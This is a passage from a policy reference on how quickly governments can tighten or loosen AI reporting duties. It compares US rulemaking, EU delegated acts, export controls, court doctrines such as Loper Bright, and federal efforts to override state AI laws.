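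### The rewritten merger form

The FTC and the Justice Department use the merger-notification form to spot deals that could harm competition. The form had not changed significantly since 1978, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges FTC to Vigorously Defend Rule Revising Merger Filing Form*. In December 2022 Congress told the FTC to start collecting information on foreign subsidies, which required changing the form. The FTC may have been planning a wider revision before then, so six months is a minimum for the first stage.

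The FTC proposed a much longer form on 27 June 2023 and took comments for about three months. Its commissioners unanimously approved the final rule about a year later, on 10 October 2024. Companies had to use the new form from 10 February 2025, 594 days after the proposal.

During that year, the FTC made the new form less burdensome. It had first estimated that the form would add an average of 107 hours of work to each filing, and the final version added 68. If the FTC had skipped the comments, it would have imposed the heavier version, at least at first.

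The four months' notice gave companies time to prepare for the new form, but also to avoid it. The FTC received about 200 filings in the days before the deadline, compared with 35 to 40 in a normal week, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Asks Appeals Court to Restore Biden Merger Notification Rule* (2026). An AI developer could similarly hurry to release a model before a new duty began. Legislators can prevent this by applying the duty to models already on the market, but then developers have to document work they have already finished.

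The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2025, a month before the form came into use. On 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, finding that the FTC had not shown that its benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) describes the FTC's objection that the judge had wrongly demanded an example of a harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented. An AI regulator could face the same demand, and would find it hard to name a catastrophe that further disclosure would have prevented.

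An appeals court kept the new form in use for a month while it considered the FTC's request for a longer stay. Skadden's *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC's Motion to Stay Ruling* (2026) reports that the court refused the request on 19 March, so companies could return to the old form at once. The new form had been compulsory for 402 days, about two-thirds of the time the FTC took to bring it from proposal into force.

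The FTC still considers the old form inadequate for modern mergers. In May 2026 it asked the court to pause its appeal until 31 December while it and the Justice Department considered another revision (Finio and Manjorin 2026, *Plaintiffs Do Not Oppose FTC and DOJ Request for Time to Review*). The Chamber did not oppose the pause. Almost three years after the original proposal, the agencies were again asking the public what the form should contain.

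### A power that the SEC has left alone since 1975

Large investment managers in the United States have to publish their shareholdings every quarter. Congress created this duty in 1975 for managers with at least $100 million in the relevant securities. It also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, lower that figure by rule to as little as $10 million. The SEC can therefore extend the duty to smaller managers without asking Congress, which is very close to the power that someone worried about a compute threshold might want for an AI regulator.

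The SEC does not appear to have ever used its power to lower the threshold. One reason is that more managers have had to report anyway. The $100 million threshold was worth roughly $600 million in today's money in 1975, so it has fallen by about five-sixths in real terms. Share prices have also risen much faster than inflation. By the end of 2018, more than 5,000 managers were filing reports, about 17 times as many as in the early years.

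The only serious attempt to change the figure came in July 2020, when the SEC proposed raising it to $3.5 billion, in line with the growth of the stock market. This would have excused nearly 90% of the managers from reporting, although the rest would still have held about 90% of the reported assets. Investors and listed companies objected strongly, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. Allison Herren Lee, one of its commissioners, argued that Congress had authorised it to lower the threshold but not to raise it. The SEC thought it could raise the threshold under a separate power to grant exemptions.

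The AI Act is similar in that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold. Companies that would benefit from a looser rule know who they are and can lobby for it. People who would benefit from more disclosure are harder to organise, and the companies that would newly have to report have reason to object. A regulator with the power to tighten a rule can therefore expect more pressure to loosen it, if the law allows that, or to leave it unchanged than to tighten it.

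A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. But an AI regulator that relied on this growth to expand coverage would miss some efficient models, because better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute. The SEC's threshold has no equivalent problem.

### The chip rule that took three days

A federal agency can impose a new duty within days of releasing an interim final rule. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that drafted the 2024 AI reporting rule, released one on the export of AI chips on 16 November 2026. It took effect on publication on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

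The rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. At 40% of their top speed, they would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 operations.

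Data centres that already provide that much power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers will send them on to other countries. The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

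BIS could skip prior comment because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for notice and comment, as well as from its ordinary court review. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the 2018 act. Export controls are part of foreign policy, and advance warning would let buyers stockpile goods before a restriction began. The rush of merger filings in February 2025 suggests that this worry is reasonable.

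The three days are a misleading measure of speed, however, because BIS had known for years that companies could rent what they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to official advice from January 2009 that selling remote computing power was not an export. BIS repeated that advice in 2014.

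A fairer starting date is 13 May 2025. BIS announced that day that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and would issue a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The replacement appeared 18 months later. That count is approximate, because BIS had not promised to address remote access in particular, but it is far more accurate than three days.

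Politics probably decided the release date. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, and his resignation increased concern that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Officials could hardly have written 132 pages in a few days, so the resignation may explain the timing but not how long the work took. The rule also had support from the White House, which speeds up rulemaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

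The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can loosen export controls just as quickly. In November 2025, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put a one-year hold on a rule about companies owned by blacklisted firms, six weeks after BIS published that rule. Two months later, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing policy for some chips bound for China.

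An administration could not easily use the 2018 Act to make AI developers report their training runs, because the Act covers exports, and a company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there has not exported it. BIS once came close with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but it never enforced that requirement and removed it in November 2026.

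The new chip rule lets exporters send chips to American-owned data centres in the five named countries without a licence if they report the shipments. BIS could similarly offer an easier export route to developers that disclose more about their models, but it would get information only from companies that wanted the exemption.

### Averages for American rules

The four cases might be unusual, so larger samples are a useful check. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied 16 significant rules from several agencies and found that they took about four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14.

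That average overstates the time for a typical rule because one very slow case raises it. The other 15 average about 3.3 years. Kerwin and Furlong (1992), in *Time and Rulemaking*, found a similar figure of about three years for 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. A 2012 GAO study found that 58 significant workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took much longer, more than seven years on average. But the workplace safety regulator faces unusually strict demands for evidence, so its record is a poor guide to how long an AI reporting rule would take.

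These figures end when an agency issues the final rule, so they exclude the time companies then have to comply. Even without that time, the four-year average is as long as a presidential term. BIS had spent less than 15 months on its AI reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it. The rule was not especially slow, since at the average pace BIS would have finished it in October 2027.

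It is less clear that procedure causes the delay. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, examined federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements generally did not stop agencies from acting in reasonable time. Some requirements may have helped, perhaps by making agencies plan their work. This fits the cases above, in which officials spent far longer drafting than consulting the public. Shortening a 60-day comment period to 30 days would save little time on a rule that takes three years.

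American agencies also often issue rules without asking for comments first. In another 2012 study, the GAO estimated that they issued about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. Agencies asked for comments after issuing 77 of the 123 such major rules that the GAO examined. For many of the rules, agencies could skip the proposal because Congress had set a tight deadline or left them no real choice. Legislators could therefore speed up an AI reporting rule by giving the agency a deadline and permission to take comments afterwards, which is more useful than telling it to keep a threshold up to date.

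### How often Parliament and the Council object

Comparable average times for delegated acts are hard to find, partly because nobody outside the Commission knows when it began work on each one. The Commission has adopted well over a thousand delegated acts since a 2009 treaty change made them possible, and Parliament and the Council have blocked only a small number, probably fewer than one in fifty.

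The high voting requirement explains part of this. In July 2022, 278 members of the European Parliament voted against a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, but blocking it required 353 votes, a majority of all members. The Commission also tends to avoid defeats by consulting national governments first and changing drafts that would fail.

A successful objection can be disruptive. In September 2016 Parliament rejected, by 602 votes to 4, a delegated act on the information sheets that sellers of investment products give to ordinary savers. The Commission adopted a revised version in March 2017. In the meantime, the EU had to pass a separate law to postpone the disclosure regime by a year, to January 2018. If Parliament blocked a new compute threshold, the disruption would be smaller because the old threshold would remain in force.

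Parliament and the Council rarely reject the Commission's delegated acts, but under the AI Act each one must still wait three months before entering into force unless both institutions approve it early. Legislators could have reduced this delay in urgent cases by including the urgency procedure described earlier.

### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how far AI development moves during a delay. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, then over a delay of L months it grows by:

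growth during the delay = g^(L/12)

The estimate cited earlier has frontier training compute doubling about every six months, which gives g = 4. Some estimates are closer to 5. The table applies both values to delays described in this reference.

| Delay | Example | Growth if g = 4 | Growth if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | An urgency statute in California | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 14 months | A realistic change to the AI Act's threshold | 5 times | 6.5 times |
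| 19.5 months | The merger form, from proposal to use | 9.5 times | 14 times |
| 30 months | The EU act on platform data | 32 times | 56 times |

Setting g to 5 instead of 4 makes little difference over short delays, but nearly doubles the result over 30 months. Officials can also use the formula to choose a threshold. Suppose they want it to equal a tenth of the largest training run on the day it takes effect, and expect the change to take 14 months. With g = 4, the largest run will be five times bigger by then, so they would set the threshold at half the size of today's largest run.

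Compute growth alone understates the problem when developers also improve their algorithms. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A developer that also used four times as much compute each year would make progress equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute. Over 14 months, that is an increase of about 18 times, compared with 5 times for compute alone. This still leaves out what developers gain by letting a finished model use more compute when it answers.

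For other purposes, the formula overstates the problem. Capabilities usually improve much more slowly than compute grows, so a model trained with five times as much compute is not five times as dangerous. A fixed threshold also continues to cover the largest models as they grow, even if the Commission takes an extra year to raise it. During that year, more developers have to file reports they might have been spared.

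The formula is also a poor guide to changes in what developers must report. The effect of delaying an incident-reporting duty depends on how many serious incidents happen before the duty begins. California's definition of an incident probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If legislators correct the definition with an ordinary bill in 2027, the new duty will apply from January 2028, about 17 months after the attack. Any similar incident in that time could go unreported under state law, however much training compute grows.

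### Every power compared

The final table compares the fastest lawful time for each power with the time governments have actually taken. The fastest time assumes that officials know what they want and use every available shortcut. Governments have tightened AI duties only where the body in charge could act without first giving a legislature the chance to object. No government has yet used a delegated act, a state agency's rule or a recommendation to legislators to tighten an AI duty.

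| Power | Fastest lawful time | Observed time | Used to tighten an AI duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: change the compute threshold | About 7 weeks | Never used | No |
| EU: change the annexes or measurement methods | About 7 weeks | Never used | No |
| EU: designate a single model | A few weeks | No public case | No |
| EU: request information from a developer | Days | 22 days after the power began | Yes, but only to enforce existing duties |
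| EU: issue or revise guidelines | No fixed minimum | About 3 months from consultation to publication in 2025 | Yes, by reading the Act to cover some internal models |
| California: recommend new definitions | A few weeks, if legislators pass an urgency statute and waive waiting periods | No report filed by August 2026 | No |
| California: accept federal incident rules | About 3 weeks, by emergency regulation | Never used | No |
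| New York: require more reports or publications | The day of filing, by emergency rule | No rule proposed | No |
| Illinois: make rules on audits | Unclear whether an agency has the power | Law not yet in force | No |
| US: survey companies under the Defense Production Act | Days | 88 days | Yes, in January 2024 |
| US: require regular reports under the same Act | At once, by temporary rule in urgent circumstances | Unfinished after 448 days | No |
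| US: change export controls on AI chips | On publication | 3 days from release, about 18 months from the first promise | Yes, but for chip exporters and data centres |
| South Korea: amend the decree | About 3 months, or less if urgent | 136 days for the first decree, about 2 months for the 2026 revision | No, the revision mostly added benefits |
| South Korea: change a ministerial notice | About 2 months | No separate change identified | No |
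| India: amend the internet rules | On publication | 121 days | Yes, in February 2026 |
| Automatic adjustment | The date set in the statute | Up to a year for chemicals on the US register | No, the EU dropped its only proposal |

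## Courts, reversals and the case for and against delegation

Changes made by officials, such as the new US merger form and the 2023 AI reporting duties, are easier to undo than statutes. A court can find that an official lacked the power to make them, and the official's successor can use the same power to reverse them. In the United States, federal law can also override a state's rules.

### What American judges now ask

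For 40 years, federal judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after the 1984 case that began it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency formed it soon after the law passed and has kept to it.

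The decision left room for amendment powers. When Congress gives an agency a choice, judges determine the limits of that choice and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. One of the Court's examples is a disclosure law that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and lets the Commission define those defects by regulation. An AI regulator with power over a compute threshold would be in much the same position. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) adds that Chevron deference never governed standards that Congress had expressly told an agency to set.

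Under the major questions doctrine, judges presume that Congress does not use vague language to give agencies decisions of vast economic or political significance. An agency that claims such a power needs clear authorisation from Congress, and judges are more sceptical if it has never used the statute that way. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-station emissions.

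The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on the doctrine left its strength in doubt. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) held, six to three, that a 1977 emergency law did not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three used ordinary statutory interpretation. The law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may now matter less than it seemed to.

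The non-delegation doctrine limits the power Congress can delegate, even in clear language. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a campaign group challenged a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charge telecoms companies whatever is "sufficient" to subsidise basic services, arguing that Congress had to set a maximum. The Court disagreed, also by six to three, because the law contained an "intelligible principle" that made clear what policy the FCC had to pursue and where its authority stopped.

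The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. Congress must give more guidance when it delegates wider power, and an analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that lower courts may develop this idea further.

### A tenfold cut under two different statutes

Suppose a federal agency already collects reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it lowers the threshold to 10^25.

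In the first version, Congress has passed an AI statute that directs the agency to set the threshold by regulation, to cover models capable of causing a catastrophe, and to revise the threshold as technology changes. *Loper Bright* would help the agency, because the statute plainly lets it choose the threshold.

The major questions doctrine would be a small obstacle because the authorisation is clear and the cost is low. If the new threshold covered 60 developers, and each spent the 333 hours a year implied by BIS's 2024 estimate, the total would be about 20,000 hours a year, or $4 million at $200 an hour. By comparison, the government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs. The non-delegation challenge would be weaker still, since the Court accepted an "evolving" standard for telecoms services and this statute would state both a purpose and a limit.

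The agency could still lose on its reasoning, as the FTC did over the merger form. The agency would need evidence that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can cause the harm Congress had in mind. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude would help if the models it concerns fall in that range.

Whether the agency can lower the threshold depends heavily on the wording of the AI statute. If Congress had written 10^26 into the law and given the agency only a general power to implement it, the cut would almost certainly fail in court.

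In the second version, the agency relies on a general law such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section covers information "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act, and the Court in *Loper Bright* recognised "appropriate" as a word that gives agencies flexibility. But judges would decide for themselves whether the Act allows the agency to require regular AI reports. The government's view would carry less weight than usual because it has mostly used the section for one-off surveys.

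That history would also matter under the major questions doctrine. One of Chief Justice Roberts's reasons against the tariffs was that no president had used the 1977 law to impose any in half a century. A developer could also argue that supervising a whole industry without an AI statute is politically significant, even if the reports cost little.

The government would answer that the reports concern national security. In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices refused to make an exception for emergency laws, while Kavanaugh dissented. Neither view has a majority. The agency would probably win a challenge to a single survey of developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, but it could easily lose a challenge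 to permanent quarterly reports.

Lowering the threshold would also create new opponents. A tenfold cut would cover smaller companies, which would have little money for compliance and less reason to stay on good terms with the government than the leading companies that accepted the 2023 duties. If the smaller companies sued and won under the AI statute, the old threshold of 10^26 would probably return. If they won under the general law instead, the court might find that the agency could not require regular reports at all, even from the largest developers.

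### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, but a president cannot do so alone. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

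The order also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would share the weakness of the second version above, because the FCC's statute is about communications. Broadband Breakfast's account of the following year mentions no such standard.

The FTC chose a weaker instrument, a policy statement, which is only guidance. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law. Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC singled out, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

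The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the Colorado law. The legislature replaced it before any court ruled, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder version based on notices.

xAI also sued Minnesota on 27 July over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, and the Justice Department supported it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company has appealed.

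xAI's argument in Minnesota is about free speech, and companies could use a similar one against disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because that required them to express opinions. A duty to publish training compute is safer because it asks for a fact. A duty to publish a judgement about catastrophic risk is more open to challenge.

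Pressure can also work without a lawsuit. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting senator.

Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year version that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted in June.

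They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, Congress had almost no chance left of acting on AI before the midterm elections, as Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

The November elections changed what an override is likely to contain. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, when the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. President Trump could veto such a bill, and in March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

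### Whether a state rule is more exposed than a state statute

A valid federal law overrides both state regulations and state statutes, so the wording of the override matters more than which of the two a state used. Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The ban would cover risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

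The table assumes that Congress passes one of the two versions in 2027 and that any change to state law comes afterwards.

| State measure | Ban on new obligations | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand | Probably survive | Survive where they are stricter than federal law |
| California statute lowering the threshold to 10^25 | Probably barred | Probably survives |
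| New York rule making developers publish training compute | Probably barred | Probably survives |
| New York rule on how to count a group's revenue | Unclear | Survives if it makes the law more protective |

Under the July wording, a New York rule would be more vulnerable than the statute behind it because the rule would be new. New York could argue that the obligation began with the RAISE Act and that the rule only added detail. That argument might work for a rule on counting revenue, but a duty to publish training compute would be hard to describe as part of the original obligation. The July bill could leave existing state laws in place but stop states from using their powers to update them.

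A New York rule must also pass a demanding test in the state's own courts, which *Loper Bright* does not bind because it interprets a federal statute. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had settled a policy question that legislators had failed to agree on. In 2014 the court used the same test to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

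A developer could make this argument against extra disclosure duties. The new AI office would have a better answer than the health officials did, because the RAISE Act expressly mentions additional reporting and publication requirements.

### The EU's "quick fix" for sustainability reports

In 2025, the European Commission used an amendment power to reduce disclosure. An EU directive requires large companies to report on their environmental and social effects, and a delegated act lists what the reports must contain. The first companies to report, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, did so for the 2024 financial year. They could leave out some items at first but had to add them in later years.

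On 11 July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act, which it called a "quick fix", that let these companies keep leaving items out for 2025 and 2026:

- All of them could omit the expected financial effects of certain sustainability risks.
- Companies with more than 750 employees gained most of the exemptions previously reserved for smaller ones. They could omit whole topics, including biodiversity, workers in the supply chain, affected communities and consumers.

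Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the act. The EU published it on 10 November, and it took effect three days later for financial years that had begun as early as 1 January. A regulator can loosen a rule retroactively because nobody breaks the law by reporting more than it requires. But companies that had spent most of the year collecting the data had wasted some of that work, and investors who wanted the information had to wait.

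The quick fix was slower than a new law passed the same year. It took four months from adoption to publication, not counting the time the Commission spent drafting it. Legislators took 49 days, from 26 February to 16 April 2025, to pass and publish a directive postponing reporting for companies that had not yet started. They used an urgent procedure because most of them wanted the delay.

The Commission could raise the AI Act's compute threshold by the same kind of act. The quick fix covered two years of reports, but the new threshold would have no end date unless the Commission set one.

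### The argument for delegation

Supporters of amendment powers argue that technology changes faster than statutes. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Consumers' Research*, observing that a law defining universal service as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago.

The argument is too broad, because legislatures can act quickly when they agree, as New York's did with the RAISE amendments. Delegation is more useful for technical changes that few legislators oppose but none treats as urgent.

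Critics object that voters cannot hold anyone accountable for a delegated decision. The appeals court in *Consumers' Research* worried that people could not tell whether Congress, the FCC or the private company that helps run the programme was responsible for the charges. Kavanaugh replies that the president controls executive agencies and answers to voters, though he has more doubts about delegating to independent agencies.

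This reply works well for the Commerce Department but less well for the European Commission, which voters do not elect, although the European Parliament can dismiss it. The objection also leaves out the effect of legislators doing nothing. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more developers each year without a vote.

Another argument for delegation is that agencies learn from the reports they receive. An office that reads every incident report should notice sooner than legislators that a definition misses dangerous cases. But it needs enough staff to read and check the reports, which the EU's AI Office may not have.

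The main objection to delegation is the loss of legal certainty, since developers plan training runs months ahead. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court criticised Chevron deference for letting agencies change course and upset the plans of people who had relied on an earlier reading of the law. An agency that moved its threshold after every batch of reports would similarly disrupt developers' plans.

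A regulator could apply a new threshold only to training runs that start at least six months later, but developers might rush to start runs before the deadline, and the resulting models could stay in use for years. A better compromise would be to require incident reports immediately for every model above the new threshold, and full documentation only for models from later runs.

Supporters also argue that creating a power early saves time later, as it did for BIS's first AI survey under President Biden's order. A government that waits for a catastrophe would have to create the power, hire the staff and face the first lawsuits during an emergency.

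The risk is mission creep, in which officials use an old power for purposes that legislators never considered. One example is the three-hour removal limit that India's ministry added to its rules on labelling AI content. A narrow statement of purpose would help prevent this and make the power easier to defend in court. But too narrow a purpose would stop the agency from using the power as intended, to respond to new risks.

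Critics also worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The efforts to raise thresholds in the EU and at the SEC support this worry more than they support the fear that a regulator will keep tightening its rules.

Companies also influence legislatures, and in California their objections helped remove the Attorney General's rulemaking power from SB 53. Unlike legislators, American agencies normally have to publish their reasons and defend them in court. This makes capture easier to challenge in an agency, but a lawsuit is of little use when the agency leaves a threshold unchanged.

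### Comparing the safeguards

A legislature can limit how far an agency may change a numerical threshold. The US Constitution does not require this, and the Court pointed out in *Consumers' Research* that a $5 trillion cap on the FCC's charges would have no practical effect. A tight limit would still reassure developers. If a law set the initial threshold at 10^26 FLOP and allowed a threefold change each year, the agency could lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two cuts. But a sudden tenfold cut would require a new law, even after a serious incident.

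The limit could also apply in one direction only, as with the SEC's express power to lower its reporting threshold. An AI law could let the agency lower the compute threshold by itself but raise it only with a legislative vote. This would counter the pressure to loosen the rules, but small developers might have to keep reporting long after their models stopped being advanced.

Mandatory review dates address agency inaction. They work best if the agency has to publish a decision with reasons, even when it keeps the existing threshold, because that gives companies and researchers something to challenge and courts something to review. The AI Act sets no such date for its threshold, and California's yearly review produces only advice.

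Legislative vetoes are harder to use in the United States than in the European Union. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress can still overturn a rule under the Congressional Review Act, subject to the president's veto, and the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. If Congress overturned a rule that lowered an AI threshold, it could therefore stop a later administration from trying again.

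The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a safeguard better suited to decisions about a single model. A cabinet secretary could immediately restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

An expiry date on the whole power can do more harm than good, because developers can stall until it expires, as they could under the Defense Production Act. It is usually better to put an expiry date on each change made under it. A lower threshold could expire after two years unless the agency justified it again, using the reports received in the meantime. A higher threshold could expire in the same way, so the stricter rule would return if officials did nothing.
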